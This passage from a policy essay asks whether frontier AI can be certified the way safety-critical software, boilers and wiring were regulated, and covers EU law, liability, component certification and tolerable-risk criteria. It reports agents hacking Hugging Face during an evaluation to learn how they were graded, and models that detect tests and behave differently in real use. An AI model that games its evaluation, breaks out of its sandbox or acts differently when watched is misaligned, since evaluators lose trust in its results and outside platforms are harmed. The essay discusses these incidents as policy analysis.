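Linux is harder to certify because thousands of people have contributed to it over three decades without writing down safety requirements and tracing each one to the code. Companies needed years of extra work to bring a Linux-based product to level B, one of the lower automotive levels. In 2019 the Linux Foundation launched ELISA, a project to help companies use Linux in safety-critical products, though the project warns that it cannot make their systems safe or relieve them of legal responsibility. In 2024 the automotive software company Elektrobit announced that another inspection company, TÜV Nord, had assessed its Linux-based product as suitable for level B. Elektrobit supervises Linux with a separate layer of software underneath it, so its safety argument does not depend on Linux being free of faults.

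After serious harm to patients, medical device regulators found a way to deal with software whose development nobody can reconstruct. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software lacked adequate checks, gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on reviewing computer-controlled devices in 1991 and on off-the-shelf software in 1999. The international standard IEC 62304 followed in 2006.

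That standard calls such components "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. A company that builds an infusion pump on a commercial operating system must identify the version, state what the pump needs from it, and review the supplier's list of known bugs for any that could harm a patient. The company must also work out what happens if the operating system fails. Under the 2006 edition, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability that software would fail where the failure could lead to a hazard. So instead of arguing that a freeze is unlikely, the company has to show that it would be harmless, perhaps because a separate circuit stops the motor.

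The company that puts the operating system in a pump bears the burden of proof, and the system's developer does not have to take part.

### The internet

No authority approved the internet's protocols as safe before people used them. Engineers published proposals as numbered memos called Requests for Comments, starting in 1969, and anyone could write software to match. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the protocols, said in a 2004 mission statement that it does not try to force anyone to use its standards or to police their use. In the 1990s its rules tested compatibility by requiring at least two independent programs to work together before a protocol could advance to the middle stage of standardisation. The editors did not require every memo to include a section on security until 1993, five years after the Morris worm, and for years many authors wrote only a sentence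 saying they had not considered the subject.

The equipment, however, was regulated. AT&T long prohibited American customers from connecting other companies' devices to its telephone lines, arguing that they could harm the network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ended that ban in 1968, and in the 1970s it created a registration programme that required manufacturers to show that their devices, including modems, would not damage the network. In 1979 it also adopted rules to limit radio interference from computers. A family that went online in 1990 therefore used a modem and a computer that had met federal requirements, but nobody had assessed the software or the data that came over the phone line.

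Contracts reinforced this freedom. Most software licences provide the product "as is" and limit what the developer must pay if it fails. In 2000, the Washington Supreme Court upheld a clause that limited Timberline Software's liability to the licence fee, after a bug in its program made a bid by the construction company M.A. Mortenson $1.95 million too low. Some licences also warned against dangerous uses, because developers wanted to sell to the general market without the obligations that came with critical uses. Microsoft's licence for NT 4.0 included a notice that its Java component was not designed for nuclear plants, aircraft navigation or life support.

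### Boilers and wiring

Steam power also began without regulation. Robert Fulton started a commercial steamboat service in 1807, and high-pressure boilers soon spread along American rivers. From the 1810s on, boiler explosions killed passengers. Congress considered a safety law in 1824 but passed none until July 1838, less than three months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people.

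The 1838 law required regular inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and explosions continued. Under the same law, courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. In 1852, 45 years after Fulton's first steamboat service, Congress passed a stronger law that limited working pressure and required annual pressure tests and licensed engineers. The worst disaster came after this law, in 1865, when the boilers of the overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people.

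Factory boilers remained outside these federal laws. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Another shoe factory in the state exploded the next year, and Massachusetts enacted boiler rules in 1907. Manufacturers then faced requirements that differed from state to state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 and issued a common code, known as the 1914 edition, about ten years after the Brockton explosion. States made it law. Under the system that grew from the code, an inspector checks a boiler during construction, so the part most likely to kill someone must now pass inspection before release.

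Insurers set rules for electrical wiring before governments did. Arc lamps lit part of Broadway in December 1880, and the exposed wires of early installations soon caused fires. By early 1882 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, had issued wiring rules. Other bodies wrote their own, and by 1895 the United States had five competing electrical codes. A national code replaced them in 1897, and cities and states gradually made it law.

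The insurers also wanted someone to test equipment. William Merrill, an electrical engineer they had sent to inspect the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, used their money to open a small laboratory in 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Many local codes now require equipment to be tested by a recognised laboratory. Inspectors and laboratories checked wires, switches and appliances because those caught fire, but no one ever certified electricity as a whole.

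### What software failures have cost

The costs of ordinary software failures are large, although all the figures are rough.

| Failure | What happened | Reach | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | A graduate student's self-copying program overloaded Unix computers | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Ransomware spread through a flaw in Windows | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Up to $4 billion |
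| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software | Companies around the world | $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software crashed Windows | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for large US companies alone |

The range for the Morris worm comes from Congress's audit office, and its width shows how little anyone knew. The WannaCry figure comes from the risk-modelling company Cyence, and the NotPetya figure from a White House assessment. The last figure comes from the insurer Parametrix and covers only direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

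A lack of certificates does not explain all of this. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the computers it saw infected with WannaCry ran Windows 7, which had held a Common Criteria certificate since 2011. CrowdStrike's software had passed Microsoft's tests for Windows drivers, but a later content update that did not go through those tests caused the crash.

People recovered from these failures because they could usually stop the cause and repair the damage. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack. On the day of the attack, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the malware checked before it ran, which halted most of its spread. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. Technicians then had to repair many computers by hand, but about 99% of the usual number were running again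 ten days later. The outage hit less than 1% of Windows computers, so the people doing the repairs still had working machines.

Luck also helped. NotPetya wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers, and with them nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived because a power cut had taken Maersk's office in Ghana offline. Maersk used that copy to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

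WannaCry came closest to killing people. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and staff went back to pen and paper. The National Audit Office estimated that the trusts cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. An Imperial College London study found no increase in deaths at the infected hospitals, though deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients. The malware also infected about 1,200 pieces of diagnostic equipment. The rules for medical devices had not protected this equipment from a flaw in the general-purpose software it ran on.

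### How European law is changing

Operating systems are becoming more regulated in Europe. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for nearly all hardware and software sold commercially in the EU. When the European Commission proposed it in 2022, it cited the damage from WannaCry. Most of the obligations apply from 11 December 2027, more than ten years after that attack and 39 years after the Morris worm.

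A manufacturer will have to sell its product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and a way to install security updates. It must assess the product against these requirements and declare that it complies. The Act lists operating systems, browsers and password managers as "important" products. A manufacturer may assess these itself only if it fully applies recognised European standards or holds a suitable European security certificate. Otherwise it needs an independent assessor. Developers of open-source operating systems can avoid outside assessment by publishing their technical documentation, and the Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

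The standards for this choice are arriving late. The first, on general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 are in preparation, and those for particular products, such as operating systems, are still to come. Governments are supposed to try to have enough assessors in place by 11 December 2026. If the operating-system standard is ready in time, Microsoft or Apple could assess its own system and sell it without outside approval. If it isn't, they may need an outside assessor. The Act sets no failure target in either case.

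The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already apply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed that they would start on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must now give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The duties also cover products already on the market.

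The second change concerns compensation. Lawyers had long argued over whether software counted as a product under Europe's 1985 liability rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) states that it does, for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A developer can't use a licence to exclude this liability, and may also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update.

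The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of damage they suffered. The developer then has to prove otherwise. American steamboat owners faced a similar presumption in 1838. From 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could trigger the directive's presumption.

But the directive would have done little for the main victims of NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data, excluding property and data used only for professional purposes. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

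Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), but some will miss the deadline. Five days before it, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People cannot sue a company directly under a directive, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older law for a while.

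### What is left of the premise

Developers of general-purpose operating systems and network protocols rarely needed anyone's approval before releasing them to the public. But regulators or customers often wanted evidence of safety before accepting the same kind of software in critical uses, such as an airliner or an infusion pump. If Windows is a precedent for releasing AI freely, its history also supports strict conditions on what people build with AI.

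Most rules came after harm had occurred, with delays ranging from about a year for electrical wiring to several decades for software. The Orange Book shows that a government can act earlier when it is itself the worried customer. Waiting was harmful but bearable, because each boiler explosion was a separate accident and companies could rebuild their computers.

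## Can a system with no fixed purpose be certified?

Regulators can judge the operating system in an infusion pump because they know what the pump has to do. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether customers will use it to summarise medical records, write code or run a business. Hazard analysis examines how a system could cause harm in a particular use and setting, and a general-purpose model has neither until someone builds it into a product or types a request. This is the most serious technical objection to certifying frontier AI. Some people who accept it conclude that governments should certify the products companies build with a model rather than the model itself.

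### Hazards without a setting

Suppose a model leaves out one sentence in every thousand when it summarises documents. The missing sentence hardly matters if the document is a restaurant review, but in a hospital discharge letter it may be the one that records a penicillin allergy. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, so an assessor can't determine how dangerous the omission is by testing the model alone.

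A foundation model is a large model that other companies build on. Its developer struggles with the first five of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, up to the validation of the safety requirements, because the hazards arise in settings the developer has never seen. Specification and verification are also hard, because nobody knows in enough detail how a trained model produces its output.

A company that makes a tool for discharge letters knows the setting. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such companies must do the first five steps themselves. Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), says that realistic hazard analysis is feasible for AI systems with a specific function. Certifying applications therefore supplies the missing context, but the company is using the same opaque model as everyone else and still can't explain why the model should keep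 the allergy in the letter.

### An AI that starts a company

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, spent six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do. A sensor, for example, had to deliver a measurement at fixed intervals, with noise and drift below set limits, under stated conditions. They predicted its performance from its components' properties, then compared test measurements with the predictions, because a mismatch would show that they had overlooked something.

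In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes considers what such a specification would look like for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. His example is an AI that builds an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Much of Amazon's value came from ideas that Bezos and his employees worked out later. An AI that replaced Bezos would also be valuable for the ideas it worked out along the way, so nobody could specify its work in advance.

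Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. In 2021 Achiam called it a very dumb mistake for people worried about AI to reject safety practices from other engineering professions. A year later he urged researchers to write a specification of hundreds of pages, setting out particular behaviours and error tolerances for various application areas. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that AI companies already do something similar for chatbots, in long documents on how a model should respond to requests for medical advice or a bioweapon.

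Achiam's proposal partly avoids the objection because it divides the specification by application area, treating one general system as many specific ones. Such a specification can cover any use that someone has thought to list, but Byrnes is concerned with a system whose main value lies in uses nobody has listed. A hospital transcription tool fits Achiam's approach, while an agent told to make a company more profitable is closer to the AI Bezos.

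Byrnes still regards these engineering practices as the bare minimum for an AGI that has to work the first time, and thinks that people must find a way to apply them even if it seems impossible. The specification might describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, but he admits that he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. The missing-context objection does not by itself favour light regulation, because someone who accepts it could decide either that governments should not try to certify such a system or that nobody should deploy it.

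### Regulating the blender instead of the motor

The case for regulating only applications developed during the dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that called for safety assessments and a shutdown capability for large AI models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online education company Coursera, opposed it in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), arguing that it could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, say, $500 million in damage. Ng wrote that an electric motor is a technology and becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that if the law held motor manufacturers responsible for bombs, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Ng had already drawn the distinction between technology and applications in a statement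 to a US Senate forum, and repeated the argument in Time, adding that legislators should regulate applications rather than technology.

Ng credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the principle that safety is a property of applications. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) deals mainly with deliberate misuse. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a link for the reader to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse to write normal marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the attack where it arrives, with email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

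They allow some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for example, is harmful however it is used, so they want models to refuse to produce it. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This correction is fair to the title of their essay but less so to the essay itself, in which they accept that red teaming and training models to refuse have some uses.

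SB 1047 was not a certification law. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) supported the bill and stressed that it contained no licensing regime. Ng's argument was about who should be responsible for what other people do with a model, and it is stronger on that question than as an objection to required testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

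*Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI is a technology and that lawmakers should regulate the products that use it. He also wanted developers to test those products strictly in sealed laboratories, and compared a product that wasn't ready to an airplane engine that wasn't ready.

The engine is an awkward example for this position because it is a component, and the FAA certifies engines separately from airplanes. The manufacturer declares limits on speed, temperature, and the like, and the airplane's designer has to keep the engine within them. A regulator can therefore certify an engine without knowing which airplane it will power. However, the FAA knows that the engine will be used for flight, and no one knows that much about a model's future uses.

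Ng has since accepted some scrutiny of models themselves. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng still regards warnings of human extinction from AI as a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation. But in a June 2026 letter in The Batch, Ng called the cybersecurity risk from Anthropic's Mythos model legitimate. He also approved of a White House order that lets developers voluntarily share frontier models with the government. Officials will examine the models they accept, but developers do not need their permission to sell them.

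### A wrong dose

Three harms show how much a rule for applications would cover. The easiest to cover is a dosing mistake by an AI assistant that drafts prescriptions for a hospital. Suppose a child weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, and the limit for a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram. If the model reads the weight as 44 kilograms, it may propose 660 milligrams instead of 300. The assistant's maker knows what the product is for, so it can foresee confusion over units and add a simple program that recalculates the limit and blocks any order above it. A regulator can inspect that program and require tests on realistic prescriptions.

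The check won't catch every error. Bloomfield and Rushby mention Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which can add phrases that nobody spoke and so put the wrong drugs in a medical record. A dose limit does not help if the patient should not be taking the drug at all. Since the fault comes from the model, it can appear in every product that uses Whisper, and separate regulators may each have to discover it. Narayanan and Kapoor place bad medical advice outside the scope of their essay and say that studying models makes sense for harms of this kind.

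Medical device rules may not apply at all when a parent asks a general chatbot for a medication dose. Regulators usually go by the manufacturer's intended use, and the chatbot's developer can say that it never intended the product for prescribing.

### Help with a weapon

A person who wants help with a biological weapon can use a general chatbot or download a model and run it at home. Rules for specific applications, such as cars and medical devices, don't cover either case. A government could treat the chatbot as an application, but its hazards would be as varied as the model's, so the regulator would still have no specific use against which to assess safety.

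Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences elsewhere. In 2024 they argued that information on making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so the only way to ensure that a model didn't help would be to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. This argument is convincing for a model that only answers questions, but weaker for one that can do the difficult work itself. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now say that AI agents can do the difficult work in cyberattacks.

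Their 2024 essay also suggested that the law could require any company that hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, a duty separate from any requirements on the model or the application. The host may see hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about the user's intentions than a single request would. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model this way.

Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, objects to regulating AI by what it can do. But governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens because of what they can do, even when the owner has no criminal plans. Whether a model should be restricted in the same way depends on how much more an attacker could do with it than without it.

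### An agent outside its task

A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices can limit which accounts the agent may use, and a rule for financial software could require such limits. The rule would cover the agent only once it had that job.

The best-known incident of 2026 happened earlier in development. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. No hospital, bank or carmaker had put those agents in a product, so an approval process for applications would have come too late to prevent the attack.

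Kapoor and Narayanan now write that their framework paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They would make AI companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how the companies are run. This goes well beyond leaving the model alone, but they still prefer measures against specific risks to a general attempt to prove a model safe.

### Limits in place of a purpose

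If regulators leave a model uncertified, its developer may still want to tell customers that it is safe. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), David Manheim argues that this claim means nothing unless the developer has said what would count as unsafe. A metal rod may have a rating for a certain load, at certain temperatures, for a certain time, and a tester can check whether the rod meets it. Language models have no comparable specification, so a red team can look for known kinds of failure but has no standard to judge the model against. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what it is safe for, verified that claim and told people not to use it for anything else.

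Commenters objected that the lack of a written standard does not make a rod weaker, and that people recognise many dangers without a standard. Manheim agreed that a thing can be safe without anyone knowing it, and suggested the narrower claim that nobody can call a system safe in some respect without being able to say how it could be unsafe in that respect. This is hard to dispute. Under it, a developer can claim that its model misstates fewer than one in 10,000 doses in a defined set of cases, but not that the model is simply "safe".

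The rod is also a general-purpose product, since its manufacturer doesn't know what people will build with it. Its limits let an engineer decide whether it suits a particular bridge or machine, and a few measurements describe nearly everything that matters about it. A model could in principle have limits too, but no short list of measurements is as complete for a system that can discuss any subject and write any program.

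### Certifying a component

Under the car industry's ISO 26262 standard, a supplier can develop a part before knowing which vehicle will use it. Such a part is called a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle and shows that the part meets its safety requirements if those assumptions hold. The carmaker must then check that they hold in its own design. If they don't, it must change the design or redo the safety analysis.

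A model developer could do the same for a tool that drafts discharge letters. The developer might assume that the records are in English, that nobody has retrained the model and that a doctor reads every letter. It might then show that, under those conditions, the model omits a drug from at most one letter in 10,000. If the doctor catches nine omissions in ten, about one letter in 100,000 will go out with a drug missing. The hospital can use that number in its own hazard analysis.

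This is a sensible division of work. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people should ask which general claims about foundation models would most help application developers, and they want AI developers to provide the interfaces and other mechanisms for building models into assured systems.

But the calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automated systems tend to ignore them or trust them completely, so the hospital would need evidence that doctors catch nine omissions in ten. The model's developer would also need evidence for its figure. Testing can support a rate of one in 10,000, but not the rates that aviation requires for catastrophic failures.

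Users may also operate a system outside its approved conditions. When a commenter suggested making models 99.99% reliable at narrow tasks, Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99% reliable there and fail completely at high speed in cold rain. A component certificate would correctly limit the car to the track, but people could make a lot of money by driving it elsewhere. Someone seeking a weapon would violate the certificate's assumptions on purpose.

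### Certifying what it must not do

A system with no fixed purpose can still have fixed prohibitions, but Byrnes argues that even 300 pages of them would not make it safe. He is responding to the suggestion that engineers need not specify how an AI runs a company, only that it must not break the law. If the AI follows the letter of the list, he replies, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the list could be as short as "Don't do bad things," but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably does this.

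This is a good argument against relying on the AI to interpret a broad rule, but it is less persuasive when something outside the AI can enforce a narrow one. If an agent may not pay more than $1,000 without a manager's approval, the bank can block any larger payment that lacks approval, whatever the agent does. The agent could still send five payments of $1,000, so the bank would also need a daily limit. An assessor can test both limits without knowing what the company sells. No outside gatekeeper can enforce "do not help to make a weapon" in the same way, because someone has to decide what counts as help.

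Engineers can also work backwards from the losses people want to prevent, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system and look for ways that control could fail. For a coding agent, one loss might be the destruction of customer data. If an engineer must approve every change, analysts would ask what happens when the agent submits 300 changes a day and the engineer stops reading them. They can find this danger without predicting what the agent will program.

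*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI systems that escape human control. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise treats loss of control as a failure of the whole system, not just the model. There is some evidence that the method finds hazards other methods miss. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work in which Jatho and colleagues used it to find previously unrecognised hazards in a system for monitoring prescription drugs and in face recognition for criminal justice, although both systems had a definite purpose.

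With a general-purpose model, analysts have no obvious point at which to stop. Nuclear engineers use a "design basis", the worst conditions that a plant must withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength. The worst conditions for a model include whatever its most inventive user tries and whatever tools people later connect to it. STPA can show how a disaster might happen, but not how probable it is or whether the list of causes is complete.

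### Limits outside the model

Another approach is to restrict what the model can do and certify the restrictions. In a nuclear plant, a protection system can monitor pressure, temperature and flow without tracking everything that happens in the core. The software engineer Jeffrey Snover takes this idea to its extreme in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026). He argues that if a system can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", the intelligence of the model inside it doesn't matter. That is true, but such a system is no longer general-purpose.

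Bloomfield and Rushby recommend less drastic guards. If a model produces plans, schedules or computer code, a conventional program can check each result. Original results are harder to check. For example, a model might design an airplane with different left and right sides, which an ordinary aerodynamic simulator may be unable to analyse. The same problem would often arise with an AI that invented new kinds of business.

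For agents, the restrictions include permissions and barriers between the agent and the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of this kind would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, although they do not consider controlling more capable agents a solved problem. A regulator could require a developer to isolate agents during testing, and could inspect the barrier, without knowing what people will eventually use the agents for. The developer will have to open the barrier at least partly when customers want an agent that works online.

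## Do catastrophic and irreversible stakes justify a stricter standard?

If an AI agent wrongly pays out $1,000, its owner can usually afford the loss and tighten the limits afterwards. People who want certification-grade evidence for frontier AI are thinking mainly of failures that nobody would get the chance to correct. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people should tolerate the risk.
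2. Some failures of AI could kill very many people or do permanent damage.
3. People can't learn to prevent such failures by trial and error.
4. Developers should therefore provide strong evidence of safety before anyone uses the system.

Regulators of dangerous industries already act on the first premise, but critics dispute the second and third. The conclusion also assumes that gathering evidence before release would lower the risk, which is uncertain for a system that nobody can fully specify.

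### Russell, Hinton and Robinson

In September 2026 Stuart Russell responded in the Guardian to Amodei's plan to slow AI development, which Amodei had compared to the safety car that slows a Formula 1 race. Russell objected that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown gives developers, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026). A new airplane enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Russell noted that Amodei also wants models to have safety certificates once they reach certain capabilities, so their positions are closer than the Formula 1 comparison suggests.

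Russell also wrote that the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI should be about 1 in 100 million a year. He had derived that figure in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), reasoning that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Earlier that year, he had asked for guarantees against mass harm in AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025). A numerical limit is a better demand, because no engineer can guarantee that a system will never fail. But Russell concedes in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an airplane and hard to define for AI.

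*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's for drugs. Hinton said on a podcast that a drug company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that he would ask at least as much of AI companies, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He guessed that only a year or two remained before things got much worse. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026) explains that he does not want AI development to stop. He wants developers to prove that their products are safe instead of leaving the public to find out which ones are dangerous.

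The FDA approves some drugs despite the harm they cause. For example, it approves chemotherapy that makes patients very ill, because the cancer is worse. Drug companies also learn by trial and error before approval, usually giving a new drug to a few dozen people first, then to hundreds, and then to thousands. This limits how many people an unexpected danger harms, but only if the harm stays within the trial.

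David Robinson oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central complaint that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

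Robinson wants frontier developers to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience keeping airplanes or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson wants stronger incentives from outside the companies, but he thinks the debate has to go beyond laws to the companies' culture, so the headline of Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026) is only partly right.

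OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That same week, it had shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

### How regulators tie frequency to severity

The FAA's limits tighten as failures become more serious, but its scale stops at the loss of an airplane. Regulators of chemical plants have to consider how many people an accident might kill. Some plot the highest tolerable frequency of accidents for each number of deaths.

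Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The HSE based this limit on the risk society had been willing to tolerate for people living near the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. A site that meets the limit must still reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

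For an accident that kills exactly 50 people, the limit allows 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year, or an average of one death a century. The simplest way to extend the criterion to larger disasters is to hold that figure constant:

highest tolerable frequency per year = 0.01 / number of deaths

Dutch planners long used a stricter guideline for chemical sites. It allowed an accident that killed ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that killed 100 or more people once in 10 million years. Each tenfold increase in deaths cut the tolerable frequency a hundredfold.

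| Deaths in one event | British criterion, with expected deaths held constant | Dutch guideline, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million billion |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64,000 billion billion |

Russell's standard is lenient by this measure. A 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing 8 billion people means 80 expected deaths a year, 8,000 times what the extended British criterion allows.

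The last row of the table has no practical meaning. The two rules differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at 8 billion deaths, so the result in that row depends almost entirely on the slope of the line. Nobody chose either slope with human extinction in mind. The British figure reflects what people tolerated from a few industrial plants, and extending it from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million. Both rules also apply to one site at a time. If several AI developers could each cause the same catastrophe, they would have to share a single limit, much as Concorde's regulators divided theirs among 100 possible failures.

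Russell's own derivation is no firmer. He starts from a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, which is 1,000 times stricter than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for damage to a reactor's core. Commercial reactors have done worse than that benchmark, with five well-known meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Russell then tightens his limit by a factor of only 10 to 100 for extinction, although extinction would kill at least a million times as many people as Chernobyl. Because his starting point is too strict and his adjustment is too small, his final figure is best read as meaning "extremely unlikely".

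The extension is more useful for a disaster that kills 10 million people, because the world has recent experience of one. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Even the milder rule makes the limit for 10 million deaths 200,000 times stricter than the limit for 50. The possibility that a model could help someone start a pandemic is therefore enough to justify demanding more evidence from developers, even without a risk of extinction.

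### When a mistake is permanent

Robinson's complaint about trial and error also applies to the industries he admires. Nuclear operators overhauled their training after Three Mile Island, and Boeing redesigned MCAS after two crashes. These fixes were possible because each accident, however terrible, left investigators and an industry able to fix the cause. The third premise holds only if the first severe failure could be too large to recover from.

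Smaller failures may or may not give enough warning of a catastrophic one. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell recalls an AI chief executive telling him that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate. This assumes that a survivable disaster will come first. Robinson points out that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use. If so, a developer could see only mild failures until a severe one.

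In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more should be reluctant to take a step they can't undo, even if it looks worthwhile on average. Waiting lets them decide once they know more.

Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits a year for ten years, but has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a permanent loss of $1,000 billion and wipe out the benefits. Releasing it now has an expected value of

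0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $45 billion

That is positive, so a simple calculation favours release. But suppose that one more year of research would reveal whether the flaw exists. The developer would lose a year of benefits and then release the model only if it was safe:

0.95 × $90 billion = $85.5 billion

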